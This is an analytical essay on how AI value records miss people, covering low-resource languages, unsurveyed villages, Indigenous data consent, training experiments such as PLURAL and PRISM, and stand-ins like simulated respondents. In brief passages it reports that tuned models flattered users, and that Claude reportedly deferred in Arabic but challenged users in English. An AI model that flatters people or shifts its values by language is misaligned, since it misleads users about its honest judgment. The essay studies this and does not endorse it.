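Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,170 living ones. Most are low-resource, meaning they have too little digital text or speech for AI systems to handle them well. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche et al., 2026) puts the number with enough text to influence a model's training at under 100. About 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, is in twenty languages. English accounts for 40.6% of its pages, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026).

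Africa has more than 2,000 languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that these languages supply less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text.

The number of speakers explains only part of this. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models shared on the website Hugging Face for each of 6,003 languages and found none for 2,171 of them. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, had ten models, and Chittagonian, with 13 million, had one. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many as Igbo, which has 31 million. These counts show where developers have put effort but don't measure how well the models work.

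A language can also have plenty of text but very few recorded preferences. Persian makes up about 0.7% of Common Crawl's pages, slightly more than Arabic, but researchers have labelled little of its text. A value record consists of judgments that people have made on purpose, so more web pages in a language are not enough to show what its speakers value.

AI systems still work less well in smaller languages, though the gap has narrowed. In Azime and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, averaged 81.0 on a set of tasks in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports scores on a translated knowledge test relative to English, and for Yoruba they range from 46.1% for the weakest model listed to 78.9% for the strongest. But Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, and nobody knows how well models handle most small languages, because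 no one has written a test in them.

No one has worked out how many people speak a language that no value dataset offers, but an older edition of Ethnologue's catalogue allows a rough guess. In that edition, 94% of languages have fewer than a million speakers each, and together they account for about 6% of humanity, which would be some 500 million people today. Most of these languages appear in no value dataset, and neither do some much larger ones, so probably hundreds of millions of people can't answer in their first language. The number who can't answer at all is much smaller, because many speakers of small languages could answer in a second one.

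### One farmer's chances of being recorded

Furaha is an imaginary 45-year-old farmer who grows cassava in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Her language has 50,000 speakers. She knows enough Swahili to trade at the market, and she borrows her brother's phone, which has no internet, to make calls.

To find her, surveyors first need to know that her village exists and roughly how many people live there. Her country hasn't completed a census since 1984, so researchers have to rely on projections and on maps that estimate population from satellite images and old counts. In 2025, Josias Láng-Ritter and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland compared five such maps with counts of the people resettled for 307 dam projects in 35 countries. The maps showed 53% to 84% fewer people in those areas than the counts did. Valleys chosen for dams may not be typical, and most of the figures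 are decades old, but errors that large would give many villages like Furaha's too small a chance of being selected.

Next, surveyors have to choose her household. In 2013 Roy Carr-Hill, who studies education and health statistics, estimated that about 250 million people worldwide were missing from the sampling frames of household surveys. He counted homeless people, nomads and people in institutions, whom these surveys leave out by design, and people in slums, dangerous areas and households that keep breaking up, whom interviewers reach too rarely. His total is rough because the estimate for each group is uncertain. The groups are mostly very poor, so leaving them out makes a country look better off than it is. Furaha belongs to none of them until fighting drives her into a camp, as it has driven millions of others in eastern Congo.

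Recent funding cuts have made people offline less likely to be selected for a survey. For forty years the United States paid for most of the Demographic and Health Surveys, whose interviewers visited people at home in about 90 countries. It ended the programme in early 2025, and the Gates Foundation later paid to finish some of the surveys under way. The surveys mainly covered health, but interviewers also asked whether a husband is ever justified in beating his wife, and for many poor countries the answers are the best evidence of opinion on that question. The programme also trained interviewers and listed households, and organisers of other surveys will now have to pay for that work themselves.

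The World Values Survey requires a translated questionnaire for any language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language. About 0.05% speak Furaha's, so an interviewer who does reach her can use Swahili, ask a neighbour to interpret, or translate each question on the spot. The sociologists Alexander Weinreb and Mariano Sana examined a 1998 survey in Kenya in which interviewers often translated questions on the spot, and found that this affected the quality of the data.

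Even a careful written translation can change a question. The usual Spanish version of the self-rated health question in American surveys translates "fair" as *regular*, which many Spanish speakers understand as closer to "okay". Some of the apparent difference in health between Spanish and English speakers therefore comes from one word. Translators can make many more mistakes with a question about duty or dignity.

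AI translation would be cheap, but it is weakest for languages like Furaha's. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through a sequence of languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 when the languages had plenty of digital text and 79.4 when they had little. On the second group, the next-best model scored 64.4 and one widely used open model scored 27.8. Furaha's language is probably far smaller than any in the test.

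If each of these four steps kept 80% of people like her, only 41% would get through. In practice, the losses overlap, because a village missing from the map is often also one whose language nobody on the survey team speaks. This overlap makes the total loss smaller than the multiplication suggests, but concentrates it on the same people.

Her values could instead be recorded through an online panel or AI training data. To join a panel, she would need a device, money for data, an account with a company that accepts people from her country, and usually some English or French. In low-income countries, 43% of people aged ten and over do not own a mobile phone of any kind.

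Zamir and colleagues consider a language too small for a model to learn directly if it has fewer than five million words of usable web text. Her language may have nothing online but part of a Bible. Occhini and colleagues place even Congo Swahili near the bottom for AI resources. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) criticizes OpenAI and Google for not disclosing how much text in each language they train on. Without those figures, nobody outside the largest companies could check whether a given model had learned from either language.

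### Would the answers be different?

If people like Furaha valued much the same things as people online, leaving them out would have little effect on the overall result. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from rich countries, where researchers can survey the same population in two ways.

Before Britain's 2015 general election, online and telephone polls on average showed the Conservatives and Labour tied. The Conservatives won by nearly 7 points. Two later surveys, which interviewed random samples of people at home, found Conservative leads of about 8 and 6 points. People sometimes claim to have voted for the winner when they didn't, which may have made these surveys look more accurate. An official inquiry nevertheless concluded that the polls had failed mainly because their samples were unrepresentative, even after weighting.

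People also answer differently when an interviewer asks the questions. In 2014 the Pew Research Center put the same 60 questions to about 3,000 members of one panel, randomly assigning them to answer by telephone or online so that the two groups would be alike. Having an interviewer changed the results by an average of 5.5 percentage points. For example, 62% of people said they were very satisfied with their family life on the telephone, compared with 44% online.

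Religion shows a similar pattern. The Public Religion Research Institute, an American polling organisation, asked separate samples how often they went to services. Among those it telephoned, 30% said seldom or never, compared with 43% of those it surveyed online. An interviewer at Furaha's door would probably also hear more answers that sound respectable, so although face-to-face surveys reach more people, they don't necessarily get more honest answers.

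Good comparisons on value questions are scarce in the countries with the most offline people. The nearest evidence comes from the pandemic, when national surveys in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda moved to the telephone. Joshua Brubaker, Talip Kilic and Philip Wollburg compared the people who answered with everyone in the earlier household surveys. Those who answered were older and better educated, and far more likely to be the head of the household or the head's spouse. A woman who borrows her brother's phone would seldom be among them. Weighting reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

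The reassuring results from rich countries don't carry over to poor ones, because a much larger share of people is left out. Suppose people online and offline differ by 10 points on a question. By the rule for coverage error, a survey of internet users would be off by 0.7 points in a typical high-income country, where 7% are offline. In a typical low-income country, where 68% are offline, it would be off by 6.8 points.

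### The language of the interview

The language people answer in can also change what they say about right and wrong. In 2014 Albert Costa and colleagues randomly assigned people to read the footbridge dilemma in their native language or in a foreign one they had learned. The dilemma asks whether to push a man to his death in front of a runaway train to save five others. In the larger of their two studies, 18% of those who read it in their native language said they would push him, compared with 44% of those who read it in the foreign one. One explanation is that a foreign language carries less emotion. The effect is much weaker for less gruesome dilemmas, and it may be weaker for people who use their second language every day, as Furaha does with Swahili.

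English questionnaires can also make countries look more alike than they are. Anne-Wil Harzing, who studies international business, gave students in 24 countries the same questions in either English or their own language, again assigned at random. The differences between countries were smaller among those who answered in English. English-only datasets such as PRISM may therefore understate how much countries differ.

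Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits randomly assigned about 1,200 bilinguals in Estonia to be interviewed in either Estonian, which has no grammatical gender, or Russian, which has it. Those interviewed in Estonian expressed somewhat more support for equality between men and women. Pérez and Tavits attribute the difference to grammar, but the languages also bring to mind two communities with different histories, and the experiment can't fully separate that influence from the effect of grammar.

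A woman who gives one view in Estonian and another in Russian may hold both, just as Baum's environmentalist both loves speed and disapproves of it, so it is not obvious which answer a record should keep. A project that offers only one language records only the answer she gives in that language, without asking her which one to keep.

When an AI interviews people about their values, some of the differences between language groups could come from the interviewer. The newsletter article *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) describes research in which Anthropic found that its model Claude expresses different values in different languages. In Hindi it tended to be warm and reassuring, in Russian and English it challenged people's assumptions, and in Arabic it deferred to them. That research covered ordinary conversations, so Claude may not behave the same way in interviews.

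### What it costs to reach people

The most dependable remedy is to interview people in person. World Bank researchers estimated in 2017 that household surveys in poor countries cost an average of about $170 per household. At that rate, a sample of 1,200 would cost around $200,000, and surveying the roughly 100 countries missing from the joint values file would cost about $20 million. A values interview is shorter than those household surveys, which ask about everything a family eats and buys, but reaching remote villages and translating into small languages would raise the cost again. A large AI company could easily afford it either way.

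One visit can also lead to many interviews. In Tanzania, a project called Sauti za Wananchi ("voices of citizens") chose households at random, visited them once, and gave each respondent a mobile phone and a solar charger. It could then call them every month or so. World Bank projects of this kind have usually paid less than $10 per call. Some people drop out, lose the phone or hand it to a relative, so the panel needs new members from time to time, but it starts with people an online panel would miss.

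Small groups also need larger samples than their share of the population would give them. If a group makes up 1% of a country, a survey of 1,200 people will include about 12 of its members, and the margin of error for the group will be about 28 points. If the designers instead interview 300 members and 900 other people, the group's margin falls to just under 6 points. They must then give each member's answers much less weight to keep the group at 1% of the national figure, but the national margin rises only from 2.8 points to about 3.2.

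Oversampling therefore tells designers far more about a minority without giving it more influence over the average. An AI that follows only the national average will behave almost as before, but one that advises a member of the group could do much better, because it would have more than a dozen interviews from her community to draw on.

People who can't read can contribute recorded speech, which has become much easier to use. In November 2025 Meta released a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages. It got fewer than one character in ten wrong for 78% of them, though an error rate close to that can still garble a sentence. The African Next Voices project recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. That is about $240 an hour, including finding speakers and transcribing their speech.

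An AI could then hold the interview by voice, but the cost of running it depends heavily on the language. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that with one of OpenAI's systems for splitting text, the same text takes 1.9 times as many tokens in Yoruba as in English, and 7.4 times as many in Amharic. With Google's Gemma 4, Amharic takes only about 2.5 times as many, so developers could reduce much of the extra cost by changing how their systems split text.

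Recording a language that has no text at all requires fieldwork. *Oral to Web* (2026) describes a project that recorded 42 languages of Bangladesh using a fixed list of words, sentences and topics. The team covered all 46 of its conversation topics in 27 of the languages, but only 17 topics in Kond, where it had less time. A machine can learn from such recordings how people say things, but much less about what they value, because the researchers chose most of what the speakers said.

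The same limit applies to technical fixes. Zamir and colleagues, at Microsoft, built models for Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, and for Māori. These scored about 12% better on average than strong multilingual models. For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, they instead translated questions into English and the replies back, which raised accuracy by about 14%. Fewer than 4% of Malawians speak English, so a model that works in Chichewa could be very useful there.

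There was too little Chichewa text to train the language model on, so much of the training material was English web pages that software had translated. Another language model then rewrote the text, including what Malawians had written, to make it clearer and remove anything harmful. The resulting model may produce good Chichewa but reflect little of what Malawians think. Anyone who judges inclusion by the number of languages a model supports would count this as a success, but recording Malawians' values would still require asking people in Malawi.

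Community projects can collect material faster than outsiders. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the north of New Zealand, ran a competition to record people reading aloud in Māori. The station gathered more than 300 hours from about 2,500 people in ten days, then used the recordings to build a speech recognition system that it says is 92% accurate. People took part because they knew the station and trusted it to look after their recordings. Volunteers like these are not a random sample, so the method is better for collecting language data than for estimating how common an opinion is. A survey team could still hire and train people through such an organisation and choose households at random.

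### People who don't want to be in the record

Te Hiku Media has turned down companies that wanted its recordings. It licenses the recordings under a principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which allows only uses that benefit Māori people. Its staff were dismayed to learn in 2022 that OpenAI had trained its Whisper speech system on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio from the web. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many people whose words are in training data never agreed to this use and don't know about it.

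Indigenous groups have reasons for caution that are unrelated to AI. From 1990, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. Scientists at Arizona State University also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the blood.

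Disputes like this led to formal principles. In 1998 First Nations in Canada adopted OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), which treats information about a community as belonging to that community. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Both go further than ordinary privacy law because they give rights to a group as well as to each person in it.

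Some groups also refuse to be counted. Canada's 2021 census had incomplete figures for 63 First Nations reserves and settlements. The pandemic and wildfires explain some of these gaps, but several Mohawk communities have long kept census workers out because they don't accept Canada's authority over them. India's census takers have estimated the population of North Sentinel Island from a distance, because its people want to be left alone and attack visitors. The census takers saw 15 people in 2011, but nobody can learn much about the islanders' values this way.

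If a community such as the Mohawk of Kahnawake refuses to take part in a survey of human values, an AI that follows the results will still affect them, and it will be following other people's values. This is the best argument for pressing such groups to take part. But it sounds like a threat when it comes from the people building the system, who could instead limit what the AI may do to those who decline.

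Occhini and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether developers can build AI for a language and whether its speakers want it. Developers can learn the second only by asking the speakers. The same distinction applies to a record of values. A designer could treat a community's refusal as an answer and record that the community doesn't want the system to act on its land or use its language without permission. This preserves something the community clearly values without guessing at its other values.

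Group control can also leave out individuals who want to be counted. Suppose a council declines on behalf of 5,000 people, but a young woman in the community wants to give her view on how AI should treat women. Under OCAP, the council has a claim over information about the community, but the opinion is hers. Designers could let her answer as an individual and publish nothing that identifies the group, though in a community that small it may be impossible to hide where she comes from.

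A permanent freeze is hard to reconcile with any of these principles, because authority to control data normally includes the right to withdraw it. A community that joined and later regretted it could not leave. Designers could allow withdrawals after the freeze date but still bar additions, to prevent anyone from packing the record with supporters. But people could then pressure their rivals to withdraw, and a government that wanted a minority out of the record could still act after the date.

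## Experiments on whether it matters who is counted, and on stand-ins

Finding people like Furaha changes an AI only if their answers change what it learns. Researchers have tested this by training models on different people's answers and by having different groups choose between finished models. People who can't answer need a stand-in, and the evidence on stand-ins is mostly about how often they misrepresent the people they answer for.

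### Training a model on one country's respondents

Agarwal and colleagues ran the most direct test across countries. They trained a small open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each version learned from about 18,000 examples in their PLURAL dataset that language models had written from the survey answers of 100 respondents in that country.

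The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the reply that a respondent would supposedly like more probable and the other reply less so. For each pair, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

A is the preferred reply and B is the other. p is the probability that the new model assigns to a reply, and p₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how close the new model stays to the original.

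Agarwal and colleagues tested the models against GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies, to avoid testing them on the survey they had learned from. GLOBE scores each society from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and planning for the future. Each model answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, for example whether to pay everyone the same bonus or reward the best performers, and another language model scored its answers. A model's error is the average gap between its nine scores and the country's GLOBE scores.

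The original model's error for India was 1.304 points. Training it on Indian respondents' survey answers cut the error to 0.943, a fall of 27.7% and the largest among the five countries. The smallest fall was 15.7%, for Japan. Telling the original model where the user came from cut the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, which could be chance. For India, training on 5,000 examples based on invented Indian characters reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for 5,000 examples based on real respondents.

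It is less clear that the answers had to come from Indians. The five countries' GLOBE profiles differ from one another by 0.494 points on average, but the five trained models differ by only 0.089, about 18% as much. If the Indian model is a typical distance from the others, a model trained on Brazilian or Zimbabwean answers can be at most about 0.089 points worse at matching India. Its error would be no more than about 1.03, so it would keep at least three quarters of the improvement that Indian answers produced. Most of the gain probably came from something the five sets of examples had in common, perhaps only that their replies take sides.

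The training method explains some of this sameness. When Agarwal and colleagues trained models to copy the preferred replies directly, up to 30% of the variation between countries remained. Training can therefore remove most of the differences between people even when the record includes the right people.

Of 176 judges, 104 read pairs of replies, one from PLURAL's trained model and one from the original, and said which was more typical of values in their own country. They chose the trained model's reply 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be chance. The other 72 judges compared PLURAL's model with one trained on the Community Alignment dataset, and chose PLURAL's 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. These figures probably overstate the difference in ordinary use, because the judges saw only the dilemmas on which the two models'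 scores were furthest apart. The judges were also a narrow group, with 52 of the 68 in India under 30.

The online panel had too few people from Malaysia and Zimbabwe to serve as judges, so the only evidence of success for those countries is one language model's scoring of another against a questionnaire for managers. People whom online samples miss are therefore also left out of checks on whether a model represents them.

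### Letting different people choose or train the model

In PRISM, participants rated 21 models, and the top-rated models differed by region. Kirk and colleagues found that one small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, while a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, since the top-rated models also differed a good deal between random samples of 100 participants.

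Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each chose one model for everyone. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members drawn from the representative British or American sample. Others had 100 members who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. Each panel picked the model it rated highest, and the researchers checked how well that choice suited everybody else.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. In the American sample, all-male panels did worse for the whole sample than mixed ones. All-white panels did slightly better on average for the whole sample than representative panels of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off. No model suited most people. Even the most popular one was an American participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

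These models came from different companies and differed in many ways, including how often they refused to answer. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came closer to isolating the effect of the raters. They had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate replies about gender from a single pool, then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They repeated the training with seven base models.

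| Ratings used for training | Effect on the model, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | 3.5 less toxicity |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | 4.9 more emotional awareness |
| White raters' instead of Black raters' | 4.6 more emotional awareness |

Who rated the replies mattered, but how the designers handled disagreement mattered more. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 for majority votes and 3.9 for using only replies on which all raters agreed. The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. A language model did this scoring too. A lower toxicity score also doesn't make a model a better record of anyone's values, because men who found a reply inoffensive weren't making a mistake.

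Knowing exactly who someone is seems to help even less. *PRISM-X* gave returning PRISM participants one model tuned to their own ratings from two years earlier and another tuned to everyone's. On a 100-point scale, they rated the personal model 5.8 points above the untuned one and the shared model 4.3 points above it. Both tuned models wrote longer replies and flattered people more, which participants tended to rate higher. Much of what the models learned from ratings, then, was tastes that most raters share.

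### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferences differed widely within countries and surprisingly little between them. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using everyday requests such as help with a wedding toast or with talking to one's mother. For each request, people chose among four replies: a model's default answer, two that leaned towards opposite values, and a balanced one. In all five countries, some people consistently preferred traditional replies and others secular ones, in similar proportions. The 21 models tested in the study matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

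For requests like these, a sample of Americans that includes religious and poorer people may be nearly as good as a global one. But the comparison leaves out every case in which someone chose the default answer, and the countries differed most in how often people chose it. Americans did so 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The requests also avoided subjects on which surveys find wide gaps between countries, such as abortion or the importance of God.

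Training can also achieve less when the replies that raters see lack variety. Zhang and colleagues took the conversations in PRISM and had a language model label the replies as a rater with consistently traditional values would. Training on these labels barely changed the model when the replies were sampled in the ordinary way, even from 21 different models. When one model had instead written replies that deliberately expressed contrasting values, the trained model beat the original in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. No human raters took part, which makes the result easier to interpret, because only the replies changed.

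Adding a new language does little by itself to change the values a model expresses, as India's own language models show. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six models built for Indian users and six global ones. On ten questions from the World Values Survey, the average American's answers were closer to the average Indian's than those of any of the six Indian models under ordinary prompting. In a Pew survey, 53% of Indians said military rule would be a very or somewhat good way to govern. One Indian model put 98% of its probability on "very bad", the answer 63% of Americans gave.

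Asking in Hindi helped only slightly. Several of the Indian models began as global ones, and their developers added text in Indian languages rather than Indians' judgments about how an AI should behave. The models were fairly small (the largest had 24 billion parameters), so the result may not hold for today's best systems.

A related problem can arise during training. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models, which predict human preferences, match several demographic groups poorly. Describing the group in a prompt was not enough to fix this.

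### Whether the differences would survive reflection

All these experiments used people's first reactions. PRISM's participants spent a median of 13 minutes on a questionnaire that included writing instructions for an ideal AI, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe those instructions as "top of mind". CEV would instead act on people's extrapolated wishes. If extrapolation removed most of the differences between people, it would matter much less who was in the extrapolation base.

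Some differences in ratings are too unstable to count as values. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that ratings may vary partly because people's judgments change from one occasion to the next. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, and the two methods gave different favourites about 31% of the time. A project could remove some of this noise by asking people the same question twice.

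Broader preferences look more stable. When *PRISM-X* showed participants the instructions they had written two years earlier for an ideal AI, 92% agreed that the instructions still reflected what they wanted. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and nobody had given the participants a reason to reconsider.

The political scientist James Fishkin has spent decades giving people such reasons. In 2019 he and his colleagues brought 523 American voters to Texas for a long weekend, where they read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Among Republicans, support for making unauthorised immigrants leave before they could apply to return legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats' support for some expensive proposals also fell. The parties moved closer together on many, but not all, of the most divisive questions.

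A second approach is to ask people to compare values directly. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that uses a language model to interview people and reconciles their answers into a target they endorse. Participants judge whether someone who moved from one value to another became wiser. When Klingefjord and colleagues tried it with 500 Americans on three divisive subjects, including advice about abortion, 89% felt the process represented them well. This result is encouraging, but participants could have approved of the process without coming to agree with each other.

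Both studies took place in one country, whose people share a language and a constitution. A better test would collect first reactions in several countries, have the same people discuss the questions for weeks, and train separate models on their answers from before and after. Even that would fall far short of CEV, because a few weeks of discussion don't make people who they wish they were. The experiments so far show that the choice of people makes a modest difference to current models. They give almost no evidence about extrapolated values, so a designer can't use CEV to justify a poor sample.

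### Language models that imitate respondents

A language model is the cheapest stand-in for someone a survey has missed. A researcher describes a person's age, sex, religion and so on, and the model answers as that person might. *Necessary for What?* (2026) summarizes several evaluations as showing that these synthetic respondents can come close to overall opinion while misrepresenting how people and groups differ. A project trying to record a missing group needs to capture those differences.

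In 2024 the political scientist James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT imitate people who had answered a large American election survey. Its average answers were close to those of the real respondents, but its answers varied less. The researchers also used the imitations to estimate how traits such as age and party are related to opinions. About 48% of these estimates differed significantly from those based on the real survey, and about a third of the ones that differed pointed in the opposite direction.

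Models imitating people are worst at combining traits. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared eight models with real members of small American groups in 15 rounds of Pew surveys. Among real people, each trait adds roughly its own effect to a group's views, so groups defined by several traits, such as older Black Catholics, have more distinctive opinions. The models' answers mostly reflected only one trait. In 75% to 82% of groups described by two traits, one trait alone explained the models' answers better than the combination did. The models tended to drop race and religion, which had the strongest influence on real people's opinions.

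Giving a model a demographic description sometimes shifts its answers in the wrong direction. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), models were asked to rate the politeness of texts as members of 11 demographic groups would. The ratings shifted in the direction in which the group really differed from everyone else for only five of the groups, about as many as expected by chance.

More information about a person helps only a little. *PRISM-X* gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, stated values and instructions for an ideal AI, then asked it to rank four models as that person would. It named the person's favourite 40% of the time after reading their real conversations and 32% of the time when it held the conversations itself, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The average of all the imitations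 still reproduced the four models' overall popularity almost perfectly, so checking only the average would have missed the errors about individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a similar result for 67,201 people in 74 countries, in which models matched individuals only modestly and captured about half of the cultural dimensions.

Suppose a survey reaches 12 members of a small group and its designers add 288 simulated respondents. The usual formula gives a margin of error of just under 6 points for 300 responses, even though only 12 people answered. If the simulated answers are off by 15 points, adding thousands more will shrink the calculated margin of error without correcting the result.

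A sounder method is to use real interviews to correct the imitations. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of a district holds some view. Interviewers visit 200 people there, for whom the model had predicted 41%, and find that 52% hold it. The model was 11 points too low for these people, so adding 11 points to the district figure gives a corrected estimate of 51%. Statisticians have long used such corrections, which at best reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predicted and real answers. If that correlation is 0.3, the variance falls by 9%, which makes 200 interviews about as precise as 220 without the model. With imitations this weak, it may be simpler to interview another 20 people.

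### Parents answering for children

Parents may not share their children's opinions or be able to predict them, even though they know their children far better than a language model does. In 1965 the political scientists Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi surveyed 1,669 American students in their last year of school, along with many of their parents. They measured agreement between students and parents on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

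| Subject | Agreement between parent and child |
|---|---|
| Political party | 0.47 |
| The federal government's role in integrating schools | 0.34 |
| Prayer in public schools | 0.29 |
| Allowing speeches against churches and religion | 0.05 |

A parent who cast a child's vote by repeating their own would have matched the child's views tolerably well on political party, but almost no better than chance on free speech about religion. These children were about 18, and younger children's views may be closer to their parents'.

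The psychologist Kristin Lagattuta and colleagues tested whether parents could answer questions about their children's feelings as the children would, in three studies of about 500 children aged 4 to 11. Parents' reports of how worried or optimistic their children were did not correlate with the children's own reports. Parents rated their children as happier than the children rated themselves, and anxious parents tended to describe their children as anxious. Young children don't report their own worries perfectly either, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the children's answers.

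Christine Eiser and Rosemary Morse reviewed studies of children's health in 2001 and found that parents and children agreed more about physical problems, which parents can see, than about emotional or social ones. Values are probably closer to the emotional and social kind. Adults also misjudge what other adults would choose. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies of people who might have to make medical decisions for a patient, usually a relative, and found that these stand-ins predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time.

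Many children don't need a stand-in. The psychologist Anna Döring and colleagues developed a questionnaire in which children sort pictures of a character doing things such as helping others or winning a prize. They gave it to about 3,000 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries, and the answers formed much the same pattern as adults' values do. Relying on parents for this age group would introduce a large error to save fairly little money. Parents remain the only practical choice for infants.

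### Models trained on the writing of the dead

ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to capture past values in language models. They gathered texts from the 13th century to the 21st and trained a set of models on each century's writing. They wanted to study moral change, and in one of their tests an AI has to predict the next century's values from earlier ones. But they started with Meta's Llama models, which had already been trained on a large part of the modern internet, so the 13th-century models may express some 21st-century opinions.

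Later projects trained models from scratch on historical texts. In 2025 a student, Hayk Grigorian, trained a small model called TimeCapsuleLLM only on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. At the end of that year Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues in Zurich described a family of 4-billion-parameter models with different cut-off dates. The model with the earliest cut-off was trained on nothing written after 1913 and has no information about the First World War. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford introduced talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931.

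Models trained on old books are much better stand-ins than a modern model playing someone from the past, but modern values can still get in. Some old books include introductions written later, and some editions are wrongly dated. Developers also have to teach such a model to hold a conversation, and if they use a current chatbot for that, the model may pick up the chatbot's conversational style and some of its opinions.

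A harder problem is that few people did the writing. In 1820 only about one adult in eight worldwide could read and write. Even in England, around 1840, a third of men and half of women signed the marriage register with a mark instead of their name. Most people who could write never published anything, and a model of 1850 is trained mostly on the work of clergymen, novelists, journalists and members of Parliament. The Zurich team warns that its models reflect published text, which leans towards educated people and dominant views, and shouldn't be mistaken for public opinion.

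The bias doesn't shrink steadily over time. Ted Underwood, David Bamman and Sabrina Lee found that women wrote about half of the English-language novels in a large library collection in the middle of the 19th century, but only about a quarter a hundred years later. A model trained on books from 1950 might therefore learn less from women novelists than one trained on books from 1850, although far more women could write by 1950.

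Researchers can check these models against letters and diaries kept out of the training data, but the people who wrote them were literate too. Opinion polls offer a better check from the mid-1930s onwards. In 1938, Gallup found that nearly four in five Americans disapproved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. A model trained only on text written up to then should come close to that figure. But the political scientist Adam Berinsky has shown that pollsters of the time interviewed too few women, Black people and Southerners, because they wanted to predict elections. A model could therefore match the poll by underrepresenting the same groups. Researchers have nothing to check a model against for someone like an illiterate farmer who died in 1700.

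### Speaking for future generations

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have experimented with giving future people a spokesperson, an approach they call Future Design. In a 2017 study by Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues, groups of three chose between two sums of money to share. One sum was 900 yen larger than the other, but choosing it reduced both sums available to the next group by 900 yen. In some groups, one member was assigned to speak for later groups. Of these groups, 60% chose the option that left later groups no worse off, compared with 28% of the others.

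That is a large effect from a very small change in procedure, though part of it may come from the instruction itself, which hints at what the experimenters hope to see. More importantly, everyone in the game knew that the next group wanted money, so the experiment doesn't test whether a spokesperson knows what successors value. It does show that a spokesperson can make people more generous towards them.

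In 2015 the town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, used stand-ins for future residents in real planning decisions. It asked four groups of residents to draw up plans for the decades to 2060. Two groups planned as themselves, and two imagined that they were living in 2060. The groups then met in pairs to agree on common priorities. Keishiro Hara and colleagues reported that more than half of the measures chosen came from the groups imagining life in 2060. With only four groups, a few persuasive residents could account for that result.

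People aren't good at predicting even their own future values. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked thousands of adults how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older reported. Memory is unreliable, so some of the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed, but the pattern suggests that residents who imagine 2060 will tend to picture people much like themselves.

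The historical models could provide a fairer test of such predictions. Researchers could have a model trained only on text up to 1913 forecast public opinion in 1938, then compare the forecast with polls from that year. This would test only one stretch of history, and success wouldn't guarantee accurate forecasts for 2060, but it would at least show whether a model trained only on earlier text can anticipate moral change.

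### Which stand-ins anyone can check

The table ranks the stand-ins by how well anyone could check them against the people they represent. A check is most useful before the freeze date, because designers can still act on the result.

| Stand-in | Check before the freeze date | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Language model imitating living adults | Yes, by interviewing some of them | Yes |
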